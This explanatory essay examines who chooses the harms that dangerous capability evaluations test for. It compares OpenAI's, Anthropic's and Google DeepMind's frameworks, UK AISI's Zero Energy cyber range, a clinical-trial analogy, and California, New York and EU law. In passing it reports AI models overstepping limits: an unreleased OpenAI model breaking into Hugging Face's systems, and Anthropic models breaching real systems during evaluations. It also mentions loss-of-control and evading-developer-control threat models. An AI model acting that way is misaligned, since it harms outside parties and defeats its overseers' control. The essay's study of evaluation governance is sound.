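# Who should choose the questions that dangerous capability evaluations are built to answer

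## What a dangerous capability evaluation asks, and where choices enter

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could lead to severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer usually runs these tests before release, and government institutes and private testing firms run others. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Before testing, someone has to choose the evaluation question: which harm to test for, who might cause it, what to compare it with, and how to measure it. At present, developers make most of these choices.

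Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model could do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separates dangerous capability from realised harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what its user intends and whether a filter catches the output. A model can therefore be very good at hacking and never hurt anyone. A model with no remarkable abilities can also do damage if enough people rely on it for the wrong thing, and a dangerous capability evaluation would not detect that.

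A general benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of tasks so that people can compare it with other models. Dangerous capability evaluations often borrow this format, but their scores matter because of what the model could do with the capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of risks to civilisation, points out that a modest-looking gain on a general benchmark can become consequential once the model has tools, permissions and less supervision. Tests for bias or unwanted content examine how a model treats its users in ordinary service, whereas a dangerous capability test examines what the model could do if someone pushed it, often with its refusals switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, gives unwanted content, health advice and hallucinations their own chapters and covers severe risks later, under "Preparedness".

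### From a proposal to a routine

The standard statement of the idea is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), in which Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed that existing tests covered racial and gender bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the copying of copyrighted text, but very few addressed harm on the largest scale. They proposed adding tests of dangerous capabilities and "alignment" evaluations of whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, persuasion, political strategy and weapons acquisition. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, so developers had a large influence on the agenda from the start.

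The paper also limited its scope to "extreme" risks, meaning, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to the social and political order. It left out structural risks, which depend heavily on how a system interacts with society and the economy, and the risk of a model doing an important job badly. Shevlane and colleagues called both important but excluded them for practical reasons, because testing a model reveals little about forces outside it and older kinds of test already suited incompetence. That is a sensible way to divide up work, but it means that scale and testability determined what the field covers, and nobody had first asked people which harms they faced.

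"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposed using evaluation results to inform four kinds of decision: whether and how to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to report to outsiders such as regulators, and how tightly to secure it. At the time, this was mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center had tested GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources, but the paper described the supply of outside evaluators as under-developed.

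Much of the blueprint has since become routine. The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and about two years later AISI reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. Developers now publish safety frameworks, which name the severe risks they test for and the capability thresholds at which they add safeguards. These frameworks can constrain developers. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, GPT-6 Astra triggered OpenAI's safety protocols in the summer of 2026 and the company paused it. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and attached stronger safeguards to the release.

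OpenAI's agenda looks narrower than the 2023 list. The company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports on three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion and political strategy are not among them.

### The choices inside one test

AISI's hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, shows how many decisions go into a single result. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that evaluators have a model attack. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

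Evaluators first choose which harm to test for, and this choice excludes more than any other. Here the harm is an intrusion into a company's network. In the same five months, a team could have built a test of fraud against individuals or of attacks on ageing hospital equipment.

A threat model then makes the harm specific enough to test by stating who acts, with what help from the model, and to what effect. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The developer commits to making a "compelling case" that it has tested every substantial one. The paper marks the framework down for not explaining how to make that case. In Zero Energy, the attacker is the model itself, working without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2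 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted a way in. A petty criminal asking a model for advice is a different threat model, and testing it would require human participants.

Next, evaluators must decide which people or which version of the model to test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which suits a question about ability but means that its results do not describe what a member of the public could get the models to do. Results also depend on how much effort evaluators put into drawing out an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. So although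 a success proves that an ability exists, a failure may only reflect weak effort by the testers.

The comparator is whatever the result is compared with. For Zero Energy, the obvious comparator is GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison shows how fast models are improving, but not how much more damage a given attacker could do with the model than with the tools already available. Measuring that difference, known as uplift, requires a different design, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without the model.

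Evaluators also choose the endpoint, the outcome they measure. AISI reports that on an earlier and easier range of 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A reader could fairly describe the same runs as 30% success or as more than two-thirds of the way there. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, has a similar spread. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones, and in a separate set of small, self-contained tasks it solved 20 of 22 at least once. Any of these results could reasonably be used to describe how good a model is at hacking.

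A threshold turns the measurement into a verdict. OpenAI explains "Critical" as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached this level. So even where a government body built and ran the test, the developer set the threshold that gave the result its official meaning.

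The last choice is what to publish. There are decent reasons for holding back. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results could encourage weapons programmes, that test materials could help someone train a dangerous model, and that early disclosure could push competitors to rush. However, an outsider cannot easily tell whether information was withheld for these reasons or for convenience.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the harm rate observed in a test depends jointly on the model, the method of drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same, so it is misleading to treat a score as a property of the model alone.

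Kaur also works out how much depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose evaluators send a model *n* hostile prompts and get no harmful answer. They want to know whether its true harm rate is *p* or only half of that. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and a *p* of 1 in 100, a clean result cuts the odds about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence. At 1 in 1,000 it multiplies the odds by 0.77, and at 1 in 100,000 it barely changes them. Halving the odds takes 138 prompts in the first case and roughly 139,000 in the last. The calculation assumes independent prompts and passive testing, and Kaur shows that a more discriminating method can do far better. Even so, the choice of question matters, because the same test, run with the same care, can provide strong evidence about a common harm and almost none about a rare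 one.

A good test can also disappoint because few of the people at risk needed its question answered, and a larger sample won't fix that. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from car safety. Regulators and engineers came to judge cars by their "crashworthiness", and in Europe they later widened the term to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A crash test that measured only injuries to occupants could have been precise, repeatable and honestly reported without measuring the risk to cyclists.

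Anyone who defends a company network has reason to care about Zero Energy, but someone worried about a scam call in a relative's cloned voice learns nothing from it, however well AISI ran it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) was more critical of AI evaluation generally. It concluded that current tests appeared to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than public or regulatory interests, and that affected communities had little part in designing them. The institute, a British research body, relied on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts in early 2024, so its conclusions are informed opinion about the field at that time, not a count of missed harms.

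### The comparison with clinical trials

Medicine has had a similar arrangement for decades. The sponsor of a clinical trial starts it, pays for it and usually designs it, and the sponsor is often the drug's maker. In Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says of the testing that "it's companies that do it" and calls the belief that the regulator does it the biggest myth about trials.

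In the earliest trials, researchers usually give a drug to healthy volunteers and look for toxicity. In later trials, they enrol patients and compare those who get the drug with those who do not. In the largest, they assign patients to groups at random, so that a difference between the groups at the end probably comes from the drug. The other group receives a comparator, which may be a dummy pill or the best existing treatment. A drug that clearly outperforms a dummy pill may be little better than the existing treatment.

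The endpoint is the outcome the trial measures. For a cancer drug, the outcome that matters is survival, but measuring it takes years, so the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint such as tumour size. This works only as far as tumour size predicts death. Chad Atalla, a Microsoft scientist who appears in the same episode, suggests that surrogates may be the default in AI evaluation, because few studies follow the long-term effects on people. A simulated break-in is a surrogate for the harm a real one would do to a company.

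The comparison is apt because in both fields the maker tests its own product and other people bear much of the harm if the test misses something. A drug sponsor can get a flattering answer without falsifying anything, just by choosing a convenient comparator. People in medicine have also had time to debate remedies, including equipoise, the requirement that there be real uncertainty about which option is better, and procedures that give patients a say in what researchers study. But drug testing is stricter. The FDA specifies much of the testing and can keep a drug off the market, and Atalla sees no AI equivalent of the large final-stage trial. Patients also take a drug hoping to get better, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

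The first limit of the comparison is that a drug has a stated use and a general-purpose model does not. The FDA approves a drug for that use, called an indication, along with a dose and a way of taking it. This fixes much of the trial's question in advance: does this drug, at this dose, help people with this disease? Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that people also use drugs and computers for purposes their makers never intended, but developers often design generative AI to be open-ended, which makes it hard to say precisely what a test should measure. If anything, this makes the choice of question more important for AI, because a developer selects from nearly everything its model might do to anyone, whereas the indication has already narrowed a drug sponsor's options.

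Evidence about which tests exist and which harms occur can do much to settle whether developers, when they choose the questions, systematically miss harms that matter to the people exposed. It cannot by itself settle who should choose the questions, because the person who knows most about how a model could fail may not be the one who has to live with the failure.

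## How AI developers decide which dangers to test for

Developers explain in their safety frameworks how they choose which dangers to test for, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules. OpenAI published this second version on 15 April 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. In the summer of 2026, shortly before Astra triggered the company's safety protocols, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used the 2025 version when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, and its *Safety* news page shows no replacement among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached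 Critical.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI starts with a broad review of the risks its models might create. If staff find a capability that presents a real risk of severe harm, the company "may decide" to monitor it as either a Tracked Category or a Research Category. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For a Tracked Category, OpenAI tests every model the framework covers and commits not to release one that reaches the High threshold until it has adequate safeguards. For a Research Category, it develops threat models and test methods but sets no High or Critical threshold. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if its risk meets all five of the following criteria, which OpenAI drew partly from Meta's framework.

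The risk must first be plausible, which means someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm. The harm need not have happened before, so a pandemic started with a novel pathogen qualifies. General unease about powerful AI does not qualify, nor does a danger that nobody has thought of yet. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a category for such "unknown unknowns". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to its removal because the category was meant to cover dangers that nobody had identified.

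The risk must also be measurable, which means OpenAI has to be able to build or adopt a test of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This requirement favours risks from skills that a model can display by itself in a short time, such as breaking into a simulated network or troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, over harms that depend on how thousands of people behave over several months.

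This criterion can exclude dangers as serious as nuclear weapons. OpenAI used to track nuclear and radiological capabilities, but version 2 moved them to the Research Categories. The company says that building a weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment that are very hard to get, which is a point about plausibility. It also says that the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI still builds safeguards against weapons queries, checks that its models refuse them, and promises to work with US national security officials on better assessments. But it no longer has a nuclear threshold that would hold back a release.

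The move reflects what OpenAI is able to test, not a view that the danger is small, since hardly any harm is more severe than a nuclear explosion. A government laboratory with the right clearances could presumably measure much more. In practice, "measurable" means measurable by OpenAI and the partners it can work with, so a different body applying the same five criteria could arrive at a different list.

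OpenAI counts a risk as severe only if a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale it has defined, which includes thousands of deaths or injuries. This covers rare catastrophes but excludes something that ruins a few hundred lives a year. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The definition doesn't specify whether the deaths or injuries must come from one event or can accumulate across separate cases.

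"Net new" means that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of existing tools. The outcome includes its scale, its cost and the kind of person responsible, so an old crime can qualify if AI makes it far cheaper or puts it within reach of beginners. A harm that people could already cause just as easily does not qualify, however bad it is.

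Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it immediately or nobody has a feasible way to put it right. This excludes slow damage that society has time to notice and correct, on the assumption that someone will do so.

Three Tracked Categories meet these criteria, but AI self-improvement fits them less neatly than biological and chemical capabilities or cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which hurts nobody directly. OpenAI is concerned that AI research could accelerate until people can no longer keep track of it, with consequences the company describes as hard to predict. That may well be a good reason to track self-improvement, but it shows that OpenAI accepts a long and uncertain chain between a capability and thousands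 of casualties when it finds the chain convincing.

Even a complete list of categories would not determine what staff test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critique, points out that the framework includes very little about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the system cards released with each model.

### Two harms that fail the criteria

Neither of OpenAI's lists includes emotional dependence on chatbots or sexual images made without consent. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for company or comfort so heavily that the rest of the person's life suffers. The sexual images are made by using a model to alter an ordinary photograph of a real person. OpenAI's criteria are open to interpretation, but a fair reading of each is roughly as follows.

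Both harms have a plausible pathway. A chatbot that is always available and agreeable could draw a lonely user away from friends and, in the worst cases, leave that user without help in a crisis. The pathway for the images has only a few steps. A teenager uploads a classmate's photograph, gets a fake nude and sends it round the school.

The images meet the measurability criterion better than nuclear weapons do. Testers could switch off a model's refusals, give it pictures of invented people and count how often it produces a convincing result. Dependence is harder to measure. Testers can check whether a model encourages a user to treat it as a replacement for friends, and OpenAI already does something like this, but finding out whether users then become dependent would mean following them for months. Dependence therefore meets the criterion only if the model's behaviour in conversation is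 a good enough guide to what happens to the user.

Neither clearly meets the severity criterion. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that dependence leads to grave injury for one in 100,000 of them. Those 5,000 people are enough only if OpenAI adds separate cases together rather than requiring a single disaster. The images rarely kill anyone, so they qualify only if lasting humiliation or psychological damage counts as grave injury, however many victims there are. The framework does not say whether it counts. If it does, the images could easily reach thousands of victims.

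Whether the harms are net new depends on how one describes them. People became attached to companion chatbots and faked sexual images before 2021. But making a convincing fake used to take some skill, and now a child can do it in seconds, so the images could reasonably count as net new under OpenAI's allowance for cost and type of actor. That argument is weaker if small, freely available image generators can do the same job, because then the frontier model adds little. The argument for dependence would have to be that current models hold people's attention on a scale that older chatbots did not.

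The last criterion, that a harm be either immediate or irreversible, separates the two most clearly. Fake images meet both conditions, because the victim feels the harm as soon as an image spreads and nobody can reliably recall every copy. Dependence develops slowly, and friends, doctors or the developer may still be able to do something about it. It can end in death, which is irreversible, but before that it can usually be reversed.

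Neither harm qualifies as a Tracked Category, which must meet all five criteria. The images fail mainly on severity, and they might qualify under a lower casualty threshold or a broader definition of injury. Dependence would still fail under a lower threshold because it is gradual. Anyone who wants developers to test for slow harms would also have to change the fifth criterion.

This exercise could be called unfair to OpenAI, which designed the framework for catastrophes, because the images are not catastrophic on most readings. Dependence is less clear. It could count as a catastrophe if small harms are added up across a very large number of users, and OpenAI has not explained why it would or wouldn't add them up. OpenAI gave self-improvement the benefit of the doubt on a question at least as uncertain.

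### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind choose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has no equivalent list of criteria. It names the dangerous capabilities directly:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones, with possible consequences as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse;
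- working in high-stakes settings with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely;
- automating research, or greatly accelerating it, in fields where rapid progress could upset international security.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and promises to document in each one the criteria it uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. The February 2026 report has an appendix of about two pages headed "Threat model criteria". Putting the criteria in these reports lets the company revise its reasoning more often than it revises its policy, but an outsider who wants to argue that some harm belongs on the list has no fixed criteria to cite.

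Anthropic also doesn't put a number on "catastrophic". It uses the word in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, although Anthropic (2026) recommends California's numerical definition for legislation. The plain meaning seems to set an even higher bar than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties, and it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

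Anthropic's choice of tests also depends on what it can measure. It is concerned about automated research in energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there and partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". Anthropic also gives a substantive reason for starting there, which is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. But ease of assessment still influenced the choice, as it did when OpenAI moved nuclear weapons off its main list.

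The companies disagree most visibly about hacking. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, but Anthropic does not include it among its named threat models. The blogger thezvi called the omission odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition. Thezvi understands the reasoning to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but says that in practice a developer has to deal with them anyway. Anthropic does test its models for hacking, and Axios reported that some of them had breached real systems during evaluations. However, its policy does not require it to analyse cyber risk in each report, as it must for the named threats.

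Two companies with similar models and much the same evidence can disagree about whether large-scale hacking belongs on their lists because they define catastrophe differently. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine what they include. Defining catastrophe requires judging which harms matter most, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, organises its Frontier Safety Framework around capability thresholds that it calls Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its September 2025 update sharpened the definitions of these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. It also described a wider risk assessment, which begins by systematically identifying risks and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability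 Levels in certain domains. Like the other two companies, Google DeepMind decides how much attention to give a risk based on its severity.

### Consultation and approval

OpenAI decides which risks to track mainly from its own research. "Where appropriate", it also considers the views of academics, outside specialists, industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government and its partners. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, adds the European Commission and other government agencies to this list. When OpenAI (2026) announced that framework in May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

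The newer framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation, though OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. It also comes closest to giving the public a role, since OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts and "other stakeholders" when it assesses risks or decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. Those stakeholders could include a victims' group or a teachers' union, but OpenAI does not commit to consulting anyone in particular or to explaining how it used their input.

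OpenAI lists support tickets, external reporting forms and press reports among the ways it may learn of a safety incident. Members of the public can therefore tell the company after a model has harmed them, but they have no defined part in deciding which dangers it tests for.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews and approves the threat models, examines the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the *Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision. Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the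 same process. OpenAI's lawyers manage updates to the newer framework, and material changes go to the committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind its decisions about which dangers to test for. OpenAI says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The company usually also asks trusted outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing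 similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

These rules provide more checks than letting a chief executive decide alone. But the checks mostly cover whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A director who doubts a test result has a procedure for challenging it, while someone outside the company who thinks it is testing for the wrong harm has to hope that someone inside agrees.

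### The case for leaving the choice to developers

The best argument for letting developers choose is that they know their models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, says the company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. That conclusion followed a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. Astra was not yet public, so an outside body without access could not have given this warning. Tests chosen by a committee a year earlier might also have missed what the newest model could do.

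Developers can also act on what they find. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models intended for release, and an indefinite hold on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It is hard to know whether the company would have done as much in response to a threshold set by someone else, but managers are probably more likely to act on a test they believe in.

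However, knowing a model is different from knowing how it will hurt people. OpenAI already accepts this for biology, where it relies on domain experts to develop the tests. A nurse, or someone who counsels victims of fake images, has comparable knowledge of other harms. Inside knowledge also does not prevent oversights. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run that used tools, though it widened the coverage afterwards. The company that was breached was not using the model, and OpenAI's judgement of where the danger lay had not protected it.

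Outsiders can also acquire much of the relevant knowledge if a developer gives them access. Anthropic shared unpublished material with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, so that METR could check part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that part, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The claim may still be true, and Anthropic had chosen the question METR examined. But the review suggests that the advantage comes more from access to information, which developers can share, than from working at the company.

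Secrecy is a good reason to protect the content of a test, but a weaker reason to keep the public out of choosing which harms to test for. A detailed test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may contain instructions that would help someone build one, so it should not be released for public consultation. But OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the names of the harms they look for, along with fairly precise thresholds, so a public discussion of whether to add another would reveal little. Even the sensitive details circulate quite widely inside the companies. Anthropic commits to giving at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Report, and including a few vetted outsiders would add little risk. In the nuclear case, secrecy restricts the developer, because the government holds the secrets and OpenAI lacks clearance.

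Developers also argue that they have to concentrate on the worst outcomes because skilled testers and computing time are limited, and a company that tested for everything might test for nothing properly. If Astra could break into well-protected systems without human guidance, the staff who worked on that through August were surely right to put other things aside. A patient group that had never heard of the model would have been poorly placed to judge those priorities.

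This justifies having priorities but leaves open who should set them. It also assumes that developers choose which dangers to list by severity, when they also use other criteria. OpenAI dropped nuclear weapons from its list because it could not test for them properly. Anthropic looks at AI research before weapons research partly because AI research is easier to assess. The net-new rule excludes even a very severe harm if people could already cause it with older tools. Each of these choices has some merit, but none follows from a policy of putting the worst outcomes first.

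Another argument is that other teams handle lesser harms. This is partly true, and critics of the frameworks sometimes give it too little credit. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI built the tests from some of the hardest examples in real use, and Astra did better than its predecessor in all six areas. OpenAI also instructs its models not to encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with them. Anthropic likewise leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

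These tests differ from dangerous capability evaluations in what happens after a bad result. OpenAI has publicly committed to withhold any model that reaches the High threshold for biological weapons until it has adequate safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group must review the case. The framework contains no such threshold for emotional reliance. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a model can improve on its predecessor and still be bad for many people. The company also warns that the scores come from deliberately difficult cases and do not measure how often problems occur in ordinary use.

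The under-18 tests also protect the person using the chatbot. A girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her may never have opened the app, and a test of whether the model shows sexual content to young users does not measure her risk. Another team may be handling that risk, but this needs to be checked separately for each harm, and the under-18 tests are not evidence that anyone is handling harms to non-users.

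These arguments make a good case for developers running many of the tests and having a large say in whether a proposed test is feasible and safe to publish. They give much less support to letting developers decide alone which harms count, because that decision depends on how to weigh rare disasters against common injuries, and knowing the model does not help much with that. The early choices have also spread beyond the companies. GovAI, an AI governance research group, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

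Anthropic does not defend developer choice as a permanent arrangement. It writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers, decided which of them had to present a safety case and judged whether each case was adequate. The company would then no longer make the final judgment, but the harms it had to address might not change.

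## How laws, government institutes and outside evaluators shape the choice

Developers no longer set their evaluation agendas alone. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on severe risks from the most advanced models, and governments and private firms run their own tests. Legal definitions shape the agenda because they determine which harms a developer must assess. If a statute requires a developer to assess "catastrophic risk" and publish the results, the developer needs evidence about every harm the definition covers, but it can ignore other harms without breaking that law.

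### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

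- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature excluded risks from information already available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excluded lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

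SB 53 sets much lower thresholds for harm than OpenAI's framework, at fifty casualties rather than thousands and $1 billion rather than hundreds of billions. But it covers fewer cyberattacks. OpenAI tests whether a model would help people carry out cyberattacks, whereas SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital, the attack would not count, regardless of how many patients died.

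The single-incident rule excludes a different group of harms. Suppose criminals use a model to defraud ten million people of $500 each:

10,000,000 × $500 = $5,000,000,000

The total is five times the statutory figure. But if each fraud is a separate incident, the largest incident is a $500 loss and the total is irrelevant. Even grouped into campaigns, the frauds may fall below the threshold. A hundred campaigns with 100,000 victims each would cost $50 million apiece, a twentieth of the threshold. At $500 per victim, one campaign would need more than two million victims to count. A lawyer could argue that the whole operation was one incident, since SB 53 does not define the word, but a developer deciding what to test has little reason to adopt that reading.

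Even without the single-incident rule, most fraud would not qualify, because theft by false pretence counts only when the model acts without human oversight. A gang that picks the targets, reads the replies and collects the money is overseeing the model. If such a gang used a model to steal $2 billion from one bank, the theft would be a single incident well above the threshold, but it still would not qualify.

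A practical argument supports the single-incident rule. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days. A company can recognise one disaster, but it would hear of ten million small thefts only through scattered complaints, if at all. Fraud is also already a crime that police and banks deal with. These are good reasons to keep small frauds out of an emergency reporting system, but weaker reasons to leave fraud out of assessments before release, because a developer can test whether a model runs convincing scams without waiting for victims to come forward.

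California's SB 53 makes it easier to revise who must comply than which harms count. Each year from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The department must consider input from stakeholders. The law lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government entities as examples, but not consumer groups or victims' organisations. Developers choose the capability thresholds within the definition of catastrophic risk, because SB 53 requires them to describe the thresholds they use but does not set any.

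New York nearly adopted a definition that would have treated the fraud differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident, so $5 billion in small frauds could have qualified if the model had acted without meaningful human intervention. It would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

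Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording almost identical to California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won back a few stronger provisions, and that California had already made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of AI developers. Hochul signed New York's final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

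The final definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's, including the single-incident rule. The final act does not ban release. The redraft lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more people to more than 50, which widened the definition for disasters, but the single-incident rule narrowed it for losses spread across many people. California had also lowered its threshold, since an earlier draft of SB 53, summarised by the California State Assembly, required more than 100 casualties. Legislators settled these numbers by negotiation and could not have determined whether 50 or 100 was correct by measuring harm.

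New York left itself more room to reconsider. From 2028, a new office in its Department of Financial Services will report every year and may recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The legislature also specified that a fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a model that reduced a company's market value by $1 billion would not reach the threshold by that loss alone.

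### The European Code and the persuasion case

The European Union combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to look for others. Its AI Act imposes obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to a statement hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting of the code's safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting process, in which a developer identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

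Every signatory has to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. To find others, it lists possible risks from broad types and works out which could be systemic for its model. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible AI organisation, lists threats to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, including major accidents and damage to democratic processes.

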